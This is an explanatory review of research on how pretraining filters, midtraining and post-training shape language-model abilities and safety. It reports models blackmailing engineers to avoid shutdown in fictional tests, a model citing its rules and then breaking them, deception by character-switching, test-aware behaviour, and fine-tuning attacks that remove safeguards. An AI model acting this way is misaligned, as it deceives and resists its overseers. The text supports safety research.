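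In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in real models. For mathematics, they compared Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 base models of 7, 14 and 32 billion weights with versions trained further with reinforcement learning only, giving both the same prompt without worked examples. The versions with reinforcement learning did better on a single attempt, but the base models solved more problems when both were allowed tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, which includes many physics problems, the 32B base model solved about 9% more of the problems at 128 attempts.

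In a separate run, single-attempt success on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% as training continued, while pass@256 fell. Yue and colleagues also found that the trained model's solutions were about as probable under the base model as the base model's own more likely answers, though they checked only two problems.

Distillation had a different effect. A Qwen model trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek R1, a stronger model, stayed clearly ahead of its base model as the number of attempts grew. This fits the idea that a model has to get new solutions from outside itself.

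Yue and colleagues found the same crossover in programming and in reasoning about images. Those tests are less direct evidence about base models, because they mostly started from models that had already had some post-training. With a penalty of β = 0.001, pass@128 was much lower than without one, even though under the ideal formula the penalty should have kept the trained model closer to the base model and so preserved rare solutions.

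### Lucky guesses

With many attempts, a model can also get answers right by guessing. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would have a 64% chance of hitting the right one within 1,024 tries.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) therefore counted an answer only if the reasoning was correct too. A judge model checked each solution several times. By this measure, Qwen2.5-32B no longer caught up with its trained version on the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems, even with 1,024 attempts. On two easier tests the difference was small because the base model could solve the problems within a few tries. On Minerva, the trained version showed no improvement.

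Guessing cannot explain everything, though. Yue and colleagues read the base model's solutions to the hardest school problems it solved, and found at least one sound solution for 24 out of 25. They found the same for 5 out of 6 AIME problems, but that sample is too small to be conclusive. They also saw the crossover in programming, where a guess is very unlikely to pass all the tests.

Wen and colleagues prove that rewarding correct answers also favours correct reasoning if correct reasoning is more likely to lead to a correct answer. But *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) reports that such rewards do not ensure that a reader can check the reasoning or that the answer depends on it.

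*Beyond Pass@k* (2025) proposes another measure, which counts a problem as solved only if at least a chosen share of the model's answers are correct. This penalises guessing, but it measures reliability, which both sides agree reinforcement learning improves.

### When reinforcement learning adds ability

By 2026 the debate had largely shifted from whether reinforcement learning can add ability to when it does. Mingjie Liu and colleagues had reported in 2025 that much longer training let a model solve a wider range of problems, mainly where the base model had done badly. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) describes groups of tasks on which the base model failed every attempt. The researchers first gave partial credit, which lets a model learn even when no answer is fully correct, and later rewarded only complete success. After a period of failure, the model suddenly mastered the tasks.

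Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, studied the question using a model whose pretraining data they controlled completely. They trained a model with 100 million weights on artificial arithmetic problems of 2 to 10 operations, then applied reinforcement learning at several levels of difficulty. Pass@128 did not improve on problems of 2 to 10 operations, but it improved consistently on longer ones when the reinforcement learning used problems of 11 to 14 operations, just beyond the pretraining range. These gains extended to problems of 15 to 20 operations, which the base model almost never solved.

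One explanation is that the model combines skills it already has. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, studied a number puzzle and found that trained models could combine familiar steps in arrangements they had not seen. If a task takes ten steps and a base model gets each step right 10% of the time, it will complete the task about once in ten billion attempts. If training raises each step to 90%, the model will succeed about 35% of the time. At each step, training selects something the base model could already do, but in practice nobody could have got the complete solution from the base model.

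Cheng and colleagues found that training a single Qwen model with 14 billion weights usually raised its single-attempt success but lowered its pass@1024, especially in mathematics. But on BoxNet, a task that the base model rarely solved, training raised both single-attempt success, from 3.8% to 9.9%, and pass@1024, from 34% to 51%.

They also sorted each model's answers to 240 questions by strategy, with 16 answers per question. The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66 after training. Yet 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that appeared in none of the base model's 16 answers to the same question. This is weak evidence that those strategies were new, because a strategy that the base model uses 5% of the time has a 44% chance of not appearing in 16 answers.

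Help from another model can also extend the range of problems a model can solve. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) found that ordinary reinforcement learning lowered pass@256 by an average of 0.5 percentage points across five starting models. They then repeated the training in three rounds, each beginning with about 20 worked solutions from a teacher model to problems near or beyond the student's limit. Pass@256 rose 9.8 points above the starting models. Learning from the teacher's solutions is a small amount of distillation, so rewards alone do not explain this gain.

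The losses may occur because training settles on a wrong approach before it samples a right one. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) gives this explanation and predicts that the losses will be concentrated in problems the base model rarely solves. The losses also seem avoidable. When Zhang, Lu and colleagues combined their trained and base models token by token, the combination solved 67.5% of the AIME problems within 256 attempts, compared with 61.4% for the trained model and 61.6% for the base model.

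The selection view therefore holds up fairly well for tasks that pretraining covered thoroughly. It holds up less well for tasks where the base model has the parts of a skill and training rewards progress towards the whole skill. The experiments by Yue, Wen, Cheng and their colleagues used models of at most 32 billion weights, so they are a limited guide to frontier models, which may be trained with far more reinforcement learning.

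### Selecting a character

A base model can write as many different characters, and the assistant is one of them. Marks and colleagues propose that post-training leaves this arrangement in place and mainly refines the assistant's personality, preferences and beliefs. On their account, each training example is evidence about what sort of person the assistant is. If c is a possible character, x a prompt and y the reply in the training data, then

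p(c | x, y) ∝ p(c | x) · p(y | x, c)

Training makes the characters who would probably have given that reply more likely, and the others less likely. As in the reward formula, it multiplies each old probability by a factor and then rescales.

Suppose the assistant is a careful programmer with probability 95% and a saboteur with probability 5%. When asked for ordinary code, the careful programmer adds a security hole 1% of the time and the saboteur 50% of the time. After one example with a security hole, the probability that the assistant is a saboteur rises to 72%. But if the user had asked for insecure code, both characters would probably have written it, and the probability would stay near 5%.

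Experiments have produced both results. Models fine-tuned to write insecure code in response to ordinary requests later expressed a wish to harm humans, a phenomenon known as emergent misalignment. When the prompts in the training data explicitly asked for insecure code, training on the same code did not have this broad effect. The account also predicts that a model can learn about its character from plain description. In one experiment, researchers trained a model on statements that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model answered in German, although it had not been trained on any examples of this.

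Some evidence from inside the models also supports this. Researchers studying GPT-4o found a pattern of internal activity that strongly controls emergent misalignment. The same pattern appears when the model processes quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text. This suggests that fine-tuning had strengthened a kind of character the model could already write.

### Evidence against the character account

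If post-training only chose a character, the model's other predictions should stay the same, and often they do. For example, when Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat format, it continued the text as part of a programming file.

In other cases, the assistant's preferences affect text the assistant is not supposed to write. In one version of the coin-flip test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed the user's sentence with the side that led to the harmless task 88% of the time and the other side 1% of the time. It also changed the subject when given the start of a list of instructions for making anthrax, with no conversation around it.

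Post-training also creates some new internal features. In one study they made up less than 1% of the total, but such features often relate to refusal and other behaviour specific to assistants. Marks and colleagues conclude that a post-trained model is not purely a predictor of text. They suggest that the assistant's traits may leak into everything the model writes. That would explain the coin flips, but it makes the account harder to test, because almost any result could count as leakage.

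In *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 190 million tokens about following a trading charter, then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which the charter and the pursuit of profit led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. Changing 164 of the examples to favour profit cut this to 13%, though in conversation the model still endorsed the charter about as often as before.

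The character account can explain part of this. The ambiguous examples fit both motives equally well, so the 164 clear ones had a large influence. It is harder to explain why a single character would keep endorsing a rule that it had mostly stopped following. The character could be a hypocrite, but then interviewing a model would be a poor way to find out how training had changed it.

### How deep safety training goes

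In the ideal formula, safety training lowers the odds of a harmful answer, but never to zero, and its effect is exactly reversible. Retraining the model that refuses 99.8% of the time with the two rewards swapped and the same β would return its refusal rate to 2%. Real training doesn't follow the formula exactly, but the formula helps explain why later fine-tuning can weaken refusals.

The selection view also implies that if a model learned how to make a weapon during pretraining, teaching it to refuse leaves most of that knowledge in the weights. The loss of rare solutions during reinforcement learning does not disprove this, because a model can retain the knowledge behind an answer even when the answer no longer appears in hundreds of samples.

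The dispute over reinforcement learning also affects how developers should test for danger. If training only made existing abilities more reliable, developers could learn roughly what a base model's derivatives could do by having the base model attempt each task many times. But training with partial credit or a teacher's solutions can add new abilities, so developers would have to test each new version as well.

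The character account gives more reason to hope that safety training can carry over to situations it never covered. Refusing a few kinds of harmful request is evidence of a careful character, who would probably refuse others too. The same mechanism also lets a narrow set of bad examples do broad damage. The result also depends on which characters pretraining made available. *Alignment Pretraining* found that models pretrained on different text about AI still differed after identical post-training, though less than before.

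Marks and colleagues expect that much more post-training could make models less like the characters in their pretraining data, although they saw no clear sign of this in 2025. They also describe how a model could deceive people without writing as a dishonest character. Suppose a developer trains a model to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics. The model might learn to write as a character who knows about them and lies. Or, whenever the subject comes up, it might switch to a character whose knowledge ends in 2020. That character would be telling the truth, so a test for signs of lying would find none.

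## Safety measures applied before post-training

Teaching a model to refuse leaves most of its dangerous knowledge in the weights, so some researchers intervene earlier, while the model is still learning to predict text. They aim to keep dangerous knowledge out of the weights, so that nobody can recover it later, and to shape how the model tends to behave.

Researchers can test whether a model lacks certain knowledge more easily than whether it will behave well. They can give it an exam in virology, for example, but a model that describes good conduct fluently may still act badly.

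### Filtering the pretraining data

The simplest way to keep a model from learning about a subject is to delete documents about it from the training data. A pretraining dataset has hundreds of millions of documents, too many to check carefully one by one, so developers filter in stages. They clear most documents with a check that takes little compute, then examine the rest with one that takes more.

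In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) built a filter of this kind for biology knowledge that is harmless in itself but could help someone work towards a biological weapon. They tested how much of this knowledge their models had using WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions. One question asks which viral vector delivers genes efficiently into both dividing and non-dividing cells. Because this knowledge is only a stand-in for the dangerous kind, the researchers could publish their models and most of their methods.

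The first stage checks each pretraining document against a list of 6,178 technical terms, which a Llama model extracted from 15,231 research papers. About 92% of documents contain fewer than two of these terms and go straight into the training data. The list includes "coronaviruses" and "interferon response", so this stage also flags many ordinary medical documents. In one test it flagged 98% of the relevant documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were relevant.

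The second stage is a classifier, a small model that estimates how likely each flagged document is to contain the unwanted biology. Its training examples included research papers that another model had rewritten as lectures, exams and articles, because the same knowledge appears on the web in many forms. O'Brien and colleagues removed any document with a probability above a threshold of about 1%. With a threshold of 50%, the two stages together removed under 1% of pretraining documents, compared with 8.4% for the word list alone.

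Running both stages of the filter on all the data added 0.83% to the computing needed for training, or 0.61% if the classifier checked only the midtraining data. About two-thirds of the 0.83% came from running Llama models to label and write examples for the classifier. A developer could reuse that work for a bigger model, so the percentage should fall. EleutherAI, the research group that trained the models, reports in its summary *Deep Ignorance* that the filter processed more than 400 million documents.

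### What the filtered models knew

O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, on 550 billion tokens each. The models differed only in their data. The researchers replaced the documents that the filter removed with material that had passed it, so every model trained on the same number of tokens. None of the models had post-training, so any gaps in their knowledge were due to the data.

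Always choosing the longest answer on WMDP-Bio scores 46%, while random guessing would score 25%. The researchers therefore used two stricter versions. One leaves out questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. The other compares the probability the model assigns to each answer separately, without showing the options together.

| Pretraining filter | Midtraining filter | Biology, multiple choice | Biology, answers scored separately | General knowledge (MMLU) |
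|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | none | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| word list | word list | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| word list | word list and classifier | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% |
| word list and classifier | word list and classifier | 35.3% | 25.7% | 43.9% |
| word list and classifier | word list | 36.8% | 25.2% | 43.2% |

When the answers were scored separately, every filtered model did about as well as guessing. On the multiple-choice version, the filtered models kept about half or slightly more of the unfiltered model's lead over chance. Some of that remaining lead may be general skill at multiple-choice tests.

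General knowledge fell by less than two points, even when the word list alone removed almost a tenth of the documents. EleutherAI concluded that filtering too little is a more common problem than filtering too much. But the unfiltered model knew little biology, because the researchers trained it only until it scored 50% on the full test. A frontier model trained on far more text would have more chance to learn from whatever a filter missed.

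### Putting the knowledge back

O'Brien and colleagues tested whether an outsider could restore the missing biology knowledge by fine-tuning the models on WMDP's collection of 24,453 relevant papers. They made two passes through the collection, totalling 305 million tokens and 10,000 updates. WMDP's test questions come from the same collection, so the training material closely matched the test. The filtered models improved but still scored noticeably below the unfiltered model.

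The researchers ran the same attack on models protected by circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's internal activity when a forbidden subject comes up. A little fine-tuning returned those models to the unfiltered model's score. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles unrelated to biological weapons also quickly broke the protection, but it did not change the filtered models' scores. Someone adapting a model for an innocent purpose could therefore remove circuit breaking by accident, but would be unlikely to undo the filtering.

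A determined attacker could run 10,000 updates without much difficulty. The attack took about 17 hours on two GPUs, and anyone who can fine-tune a model for an hour can usually do it for a week. O'Brien and colleagues think finding the text to train on would be harder. WMDP's data and questions cost more than $200,000 to produce, and they cover only relatively harmless material. Collecting a dangerous equivalent would take more expertise, though nobody knows how much of that material an attacker would need.

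Filtering offers almost no protection when the missing information is in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude write 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. A filtered model's answers were close to random without the abstract, but it did nearly as well as the unfiltered model when the abstract was in the prompt, because it could still read and understand a scientific text. A filtered model connected to a search engine could likewise look up much of what it had never learned. The researchers point out that the person could use the search engine too, so the model would add less.

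Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model largely stopped it from using the abstracts. But no combination of defences worked when the researchers both fine-tuned the model and gave it the abstracts.

On a hosted service, a model's ability to use information supplied to it can be an advantage. The developer could keep information about dangerous biology in a separate database and connect the model to it only for trusted users, such as vaccine researchers. With an open-weight model, anyone can supply that information.

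O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching the models false biology by having Claude rewrite the papers with errors and adding the rewritten versions to the midtraining data. This seemed to slow relearning slightly, but it was not clearly better than filtering alone, and it often raised the filtered models' scores. The researchers suspect that even incorrect biology made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

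### Finer filters and larger models

Deleting whole documents wastes good text, because an otherwise harmless document often contains a few unwanted sentences. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) describes a method that filters individual tokens instead. According to *DETER* (2026), token-level filtering preserves more useful knowledge for the same amount of unwanted knowledge removed. It also works better in larger models, and still works despite labelling mistakes if pretraining is long enough. The largest models in that comparison had only 1.8 billion weights.

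*DETER* tests a form of tamper-resistant training and compares it with filtering. Instead of discarding the dangerous text, the developer occasionally uses it during pretraining for updates meant to make the subject harder to learn later.

Developers of biological models, which are trained on DNA or protein sequences instead of text, already filter their data. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) gives two examples. Evo 2's training data excludes the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other eukaryotes, and ESM3-open's excludes a large set of viral proteins.

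Filtering has also reportedly failed in at least one widely used language model. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, cite OpenAI's finding that filtering was ineffective in gpt-oss, its open-weight model. They can't say why, because developers rarely publish how much data they removed or how much computing they used for filtering. A poor filter or the difference in scale could explain the result. Casper and colleagues leave open whether larger models, which learn more from each example, need stricter filtering.

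Even a perfect filter might not be enough, because a model can sometimes infer facts that no single document states. In some subjects, harmful knowledge is also hard to separate from useful knowledge. Much of what a programmer needs to know to defend a computer network is also useful for attacking one, so filtering out material that helps attackers would also remove material needed for defense.

### Why toxicity is different

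In 2025, Maini and colleagues and Li and colleagues separately trained models on data from which toxic and other harmful text had been filtered out. After safety fine-tuning, some of these models were easier to trick into giving harmful answers than models trained on unfiltered data. O'Brien and colleagues then tested some of Maini's models. They found that filtering did not consistently make the models more resistant to harmful fine-tuning, and that a prompt full of bad examples could still make them behave badly.

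O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the difference is between knowledge and propensities, meaning tendencies to behave in certain ways. A fact about a virus is precise and appears in few documents, so deleting those documents keeps a model from learning it. Being abusive or agreeing to a harmful request takes no special information. A model that has learned ordinary English has the words to insult someone, and it can learn from millions of harmless conversations to go along with requests.

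Filtering can also remove knowledge that safety training needs. Maini, Li and their colleagues argued that a model has to understand harmful behaviour to avoid it. For example, a model can more easily refuse to help with a scam if it can recognise one.

This explanation is a hypothesis, and one piece of evidence fits it poorly. Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering seems to work for whole scientific fields but not for narrower topics. If the simplest version of the explanation were right, facts about a narrow topic should be the easiest to remove, because they are also precise and appear in few documents. Perhaps a model that knows the rest of a field can infer or quickly relearn one missing piece. If so, a developer would have to remove a wide area of science to keep a model from learning a small part of it, and the model would lose more useful knowledge than the Deep Ignorance results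 suggest.

### Adding text about well-behaved AI

Since deleting bad text from the training data is an unreliable way to change a model's behaviour, some researchers add good text. They expect a base model asked to write as an AI assistant to draw on all the text about AI in its training data, including descriptions of films about killer robots and research papers about deceptive machines. *Alignment Pretraining* tests this approach on models the same size as those in Deep Ignorance, and uses one of the unfiltered Deep Ignorance checkpoints as its baseline.

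The researchers wrote 4,174 scenarios with Claude's help, each offering an AI a choice between an aligned and a misaligned action. In one, an AI is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the goals in the official specification or, secretly, to the designer AI's own goals. The misaligned action always offers the AI some advantage, such as more resources or avoiding shutdown.

Other models wrote thousands of documents for each of 2,671 scenarios, describing AI systems in similar situations and explaining why the AI acted as it did. The documents included news stories, textbook chapters, science fiction and research papers. The researchers left the remaining 1,503 scenarios without such documents to see whether any effect spread to them. They then trained one model on ordinary text, one on text with most of the material about AI filtered out, and two on text in which extra documents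 made up about 1% of the tokens.

| Training text | Misaligned choices, scenarios with matching documents | Misaligned choices, other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| about 1% extra, on misbehaving AI | 51% | 40% |
| about 1% extra, on well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

Removing text about AI helped, although filtering had done little against toxicity. Adding good examples worked much better, and the effect carried over to scenarios that the documents didn't cover. The documents about misbehaving AI did less harm than one might expect, and none in those scenarios.

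Because each question has two options and the researchers tried them in both orders, guessing would give 50%. The model trained on ordinary text therefore had almost no preference, rather than a strong inclination to misbehave. Training on the good documents produced a clear preference. The questions measure what the model predicts an AI would do in a short scenario, not what the model itself would do during a long task with real tools and something to gain.

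The researchers then put all four models through the same post-training, with 2.15 million example conversations and 270,000 preference pairs. When prompted to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on the good documents chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the one trained on ordinary text. The model trained on the bad documents also did better than the one trained on ordinary text. Again, one explanation is that a model that has learned what bad behaviour looks like is easier to train out of it.

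Post-training made the best model slightly worse. The safety examples used in post-training were mostly about toxic language and requests for dangerous help, while the documents added earlier were about deception and seeking power. A developer who wants the two stages to reinforce each other would need to coordinate their content.

The method lowered average scores on seven tests of general ability by at most four percentage points. Adding the documents only during midtraining, the last tenth of training, gave most of the benefit, so developers can try the method on an existing base model without repeating pretraining.

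### When to start

It is less clear whether safety material works better early or late. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained models with 1.7 billion weights on 600 billion tokens and varied only when they introduced the material, which was at the start, after 20% of training or after 60%. The two models that received it later trained only on safe text until then. A fourth model never received the safety material and trained on safe text throughout, like a fully filtered model.

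A Llama model produced the safety material from harmful web pages. It rewrote many of them to keep the facts and explain why the behaviour was dangerous, and turned the worst into conversations in which an assistant declines a request. In one version of the experiment, the researchers also scattered a warning token through harmful text, so that the model being trained would learn to predict the token whenever its own writing became harmful. Software running the model could then discard any draft in which the token became likely.

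With ordinary sampling and no such software, the base models were safest when the material began after 20% or 60% of training. The model trained only on safe text was the least safe, which supports the view that a model needs some exposure to harmful material to avoid it. After instruction training, starting the material in the middle of training still gave the best results. After further fine-tuning on harmless school mathematics, which can still weaken refusals, starting it immediately or after 20% of training did best.

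With the warning-token software, starting at the very beginning of training worked best, possibly because the model had more practice with the token. But anyone who downloads the weights can run them without that software.

Introducing safety material early did not visibly reduce general ability. Models that received it from the start averaged 37.2% on seven standard tests, compared with 36.1% for models trained only on safe text, and they refused fewer harmless requests. Based on these results, starting about 20% of the way through training is a reasonable compromise, but the experiment used only one small model design. It also changed both the timing and the total amount of safety material, because models that started later received less.

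### The charter and the cheapest crew

*Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining* is the most demanding test of behavioural midtraining so far. Baines and colleagues taught three models a set of rules, then gave the models reasons to break them. The largest model had about 110 billion weights. Midtraining used up to a billion tokens, half of which were ordinary text, included to protect the models' other skills.

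The models act as clerks in an invented trading world and use a charter to decide which crew gets each voyage. For example, a crew must have enough skill and any required specialty, and the qualified crew with the fewest voyages that year comes first. The charter never mentions price. The rival motive is to hire the cheapest crew, and the crew chosen under the charter costs on average about one and a half times as much as the cheapest one.

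The largest model is the one described earlier, whose rate of following the charter fell from 90% to 13% when 164 of its 8,192 fine-tuning examples favoured profit. The other examples were ambiguous, because following the charter and maximising profit led to the same choice of crew. In the reverse test, a model midtrained on documents about maximising profit chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time after fine-tuning on ambiguous examples alone, and 46% of the time when 164 examples favoured the charter. When all the examples were ambiguous, the midtraining documents determined how each model interpreted them.

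The conflicting examples also made the charter model more sensitive to price. It abandoned the charter more often as following it became more expensive.

#### Rules without demonstrations

Developers can't demonstrate good behaviour in every situation a model will meet, so they hope midtraining can cover the rest. To test this, Baines and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples that always followed the charter but depended on only five of its seven rules. The other two rules appeared only in the midtraining documents.

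Models learned the five demonstrated rules completely with or without charter midtraining. On the two undemonstrated rules, midtraining raised the largest model's score from 19% to 53% and a 27-billion-weight Gemma model's score from 26% to 37%. Some of the midtraining documents showed AI clerks applying these two rules in particular cases. Both models improved less when the researchers replaced those documents with general descriptions of clerks who follow the rules.

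A second experiment gave a worse result. The researchers taught models about "Python 4", an invented programming language in which every line ends with two semicolons and a statement can be true, false or "Perhaps". They then fine-tuned the models on demonstrations of half the language's rules. As fine-tuning went on, models of every size tested used the other half less. They had apparently learned that only the demonstrated rules mattered.

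#### Reinforcement learning

Midtraining also had less effect when it was followed by reinforcement learning instead of training on example answers. A Gemma 4 model with 26 billion weights, midtrained on the charter and then fine-tuned on ambiguous examples, followed the charter 34 percentage points more often than a model midtrained on unrelated text. With reinforcement learning on the same kind of ambiguous decisions, and no visible reasoning, the difference was only 8 points, and both models mostly chose the cheapest crew.

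Midtraining made the model moderately more likely to follow the charter when it could reason before answering, and reinforcement learning slightly reduced this advantage. The model often used the charter in its reasoning to narrow down the options, sometimes quoting it word for word, and then hired the cheapest crew anyway. Baines and colleagues could not tell whether it had forgotten some of the rules or was ignoring them.

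One possible reason is that comparing prices is simpler than applying several rules in order. In ambiguous cases both methods earn the same reward, so training doesn't favor the harder one.

These results come mostly from single training runs in invented settings. Baines and colleagues based their methods on published work, and they expect leading companies to have better ones.

### Reconciling the results

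Other researchers reported more success in 2026. According to Baines and colleagues, Chloe Li and colleagues found that midtraining on documents about a developer's written guidelines for model behaviour could shape what a model learned from later fine-tuning. The 90% result reproduces that basic effect.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) responded to earlier Anthropic research, which had found that models from several companies would sometimes blackmail engineers in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. According to Baines and colleagues, training Claude on documents about its constitution improved its behaviour in similar tests that its training had not covered, and the improvement could last through reinforcement learning.

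The evidence from companies is mixed. Baines and colleagues also cite Korbak and colleagues at OpenAI, who found that the effects of midtraining tended to disappear after training for reasoning, and saw no clear improvement in more realistic tests. Cho and colleagues reported gains in several settings, but the gains were smaller when the model had to resist pressure.

The simplest way to reconcile these results is to suppose that they depend on whether post-training agrees with the documents. On the character account of post-training, each example is evidence about what sort of character the assistant is, so a small disagreement could matter a lot. Suppose midtraining leaves the odds at 9 to 1 that the clerk follows the charter rather than seeking profit. An ambiguous example, which both kinds of clerk would answer the same way, doesn't change the odds. A conflicting example that a profit-seeking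 clerk would produce 95% of the time and a charter-following clerk 5% of the time divides the odds by 19, bringing them to roughly 1 to 2. A second such example brings them to about 1 to 40.

On this view, comparing 190 million tokens of midtraining with 2% of the fine-tuning data is misleading, because the other 98% contained no evidence about the clerk's motive. Real training is less abrupt than the calculation implies, since the model still followed the charter 13% of the time. But by this reasoning, a company could get lasting benefits from midtraining if its post-training consistently rewards the behaviour its documents describe, though a few careless examples could undo them. Baines and colleagues likewise conclude that midtraining works well alongside post-training that fully specifies the desired behaviour.

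Later training can remove the benefit of an earlier safety measure even when the two don't conflict. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, trained a Llama model with 8 billion weights on about 3,000 documents that presented concern for animals as part of competent decision-making. The model scored 77% on a 26-question test of compassionate reasoning, compared with 40% for a model trained on question-and-answer pairs with similar content. This advantage disappeared after 5,000 examples of unrelated instruction training, none of which argued against compassion.

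The amount of text may explain that case. Brazilek and Tidmarsh used about 5 million tokens of documents, while the Alignment Pretraining models, whose effect survived a much longer post-training, had about 5.5 billion. A large amount of text may keep a model from gradually forgetting a lesson, but it doesn't seem to protect the lesson from fine-tuning that contradicts it. In the stress test, the type of fine-tuning examples mattered more than the amount of midtraining at every size that Baines and colleagues compared.

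The model's familiarity with what the documents describe may also matter. A base model's training data includes many descriptions of honest and careful people, so documents about an honest AI can build on characters the model can already write. A rule that gives voyages to the crew with the fewest trips does not appear in that data, so the model has to learn it entirely from the new documents.

Two experiments would help separate these explanations. One would take a midtraining recipe that worked at a large company and change 2% of its post-training data to favour the opposite behaviour. The other would repeat the trading experiment but reward the model for following the charter whenever it conflicted with profit. If the model then followed the undemonstrated rules too, the main problem in the stress test would have been its ambiguous post-training.

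### Grafting

Research on midtraining is slow because each new set of documents requires another round of post-training before researchers can see how the assistant behaves. Many therefore train the finished assistant directly on the documents, but this can damage it. *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto* (Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues, 2026) proposes a shortcut called grafting, which Baines and colleagues used for their reinforcement learning experiments.

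Grafting works by adding and subtracting weights. Let θ_base be the weights of a base model and θ_post those of the assistant made from it. The researchers train the base model on their documents and record the change in its weights, Δ. They then add Δ to the assistant:

θ_graft = θ_post + Δ = θ_base + Δ + (θ_post − θ_base)

This resembles midtraining because the right-hand side starts with the base model, adds what the documents taught, and then adds the change that post-training made. Usually Δ is an adapter, a small set of extra weights trained separately and added to a model whose own weights stay fixed. The two models need the same structure, and the method works best when the base model is the one the assistant was trained from, because both changes then start from the same weights.

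Nutter and colleagues tested the method on four unusual traits, including excessive concern for animal welfare and self-promotion. The documents that taught each trait also mentioned invented companies and people. Grafted models treated these as real at least as firmly as models trained directly on the documents did.

Direct training also raised the probability that models gave to claims the documents never mentioned. A Qwen model with 14 billion weights, asked in various ways whether Harry Potter was real, originally gave this a probability of 1%. Direct training raised it to 55%, and grafting raised it to 25%. The models' preferences between pairs of options also stayed more consistent with grafting, but both methods reduced general ability by similar amounts.

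The trait was sometimes weaker after grafting than after direct training. On a 0 to 100 scale of how strongly replies showed the trait, a Llama model with 70 billion weights scored 27 originally, 75 after direct training and 43 after grafting. The Qwen model scored 25, 61 and 54. A second stage of training, in which the models learned to conceal the trait in unrelated conversations, nearly eliminated the difference.

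The method also worked on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 284 billion weights and had extensive reinforcement learning. Compared with direct training, grafting avoided 61% of the damage to the consistency of the model's preferences and 37% of the false beliefs. In Olmo 3, an adapter trained on the base model could be added to the assistant after supervised fine-tuning, preference training or reinforcement learning, with similar advantages each time, so one adapter can be used for a whole series of releases.

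Nutter and colleagues also carried out real midtraining followed by instruction training on one model, and found that grafting matched the result more closely than direct training did. But in real midtraining, post-training starts from a model that has already learned from the documents, and it can strengthen or undo what the model learned. Grafting instead adds a post-training change that was calculated without the documents. Researchers can therefore use a graft to test how this learning affects a finished assistant, but not whether it would have survived the assistant's own post-training.

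## Safety measures applied during post-training and around the deployed model

Most of a developer's safety work begins after the base model is finished. Post-training teaches the model which requests to refuse and how to help safely with others. The developer then adds filters, account checks and monitoring around the deployed model.

### Refusals, preferences and written principles

**Supervised fine-tuning** comes first. Some of the safety examples are refusals, and others show safe help, such as telling a drug user how to recognise an overdose without advising on doses. The training set also needs harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a Python process, or the model may learn to refuse those too. After this training, the model is likely to refuse requests that resemble the ones refused in the examples.

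People can provide the comparisons used in **preference training**. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two products built on one model, describes paid workers who choose between answers, evaluate safety and try to provoke bad behaviour. Comparisons can teach distinctions that are hard to convey with single examples, such as the difference between a curt refusal and one that explains the problem and offers an alternative.

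**Training on written principles** reduces the need for human labels. The developer describes the behaviour it wants in a document, which Anthropic calls a constitution and OpenAI calls a Model Spec, and has a model apply the document. In constitutional AI, which Anthropic published in 2022, a model criticises its own draft answers against a written principle and rewrites them, and the developer fine-tunes on the rewrites. A model then judges which of two answers fits the principles better, and the developer uses the judged pairs for preference training. OpenAI's deliberative alignment, from 2024, trains a model to reason about the text of a safety specification before it answers.

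These methods need a written set of principles, a supply of prompts and a model that can judge responses sensibly against the principles. They can cover far more situations than people could label, but the trained model learns the judging model's interpretation of the principles, including its mistakes. Anthropic says the post-training of Mythos 5 aimed to produce an assistant that behaves according to the values in Claude's constitution, but it does not give the data or the proportions in its description of the training process.

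**Reinforcement learning** for safety needs prompts, simulated tasks for agents, and a scoring rule that penalises both harmful help and needless refusal. It can change behaviour that spans many steps, such as whether an agent deletes files it wasn't asked to touch.

A model trained on scores may learn to satisfy the grader instead of the principle behind the score. Anthropic found that Mythos 5's awareness of being graded increased during training and was lower in deployment. In a separate test on 200 scenarios, researchers suppressed three patterns of internal activity linked to the model suspecting a test. Suppressing one of them clearly increased misbehaviour, and the model often noted a concern in its reasoning but went ahead anyway. But suppressing unrelated patterns sometimes had a comparable effect, so this is only weak evidence that the model behaves better when it suspects a test.

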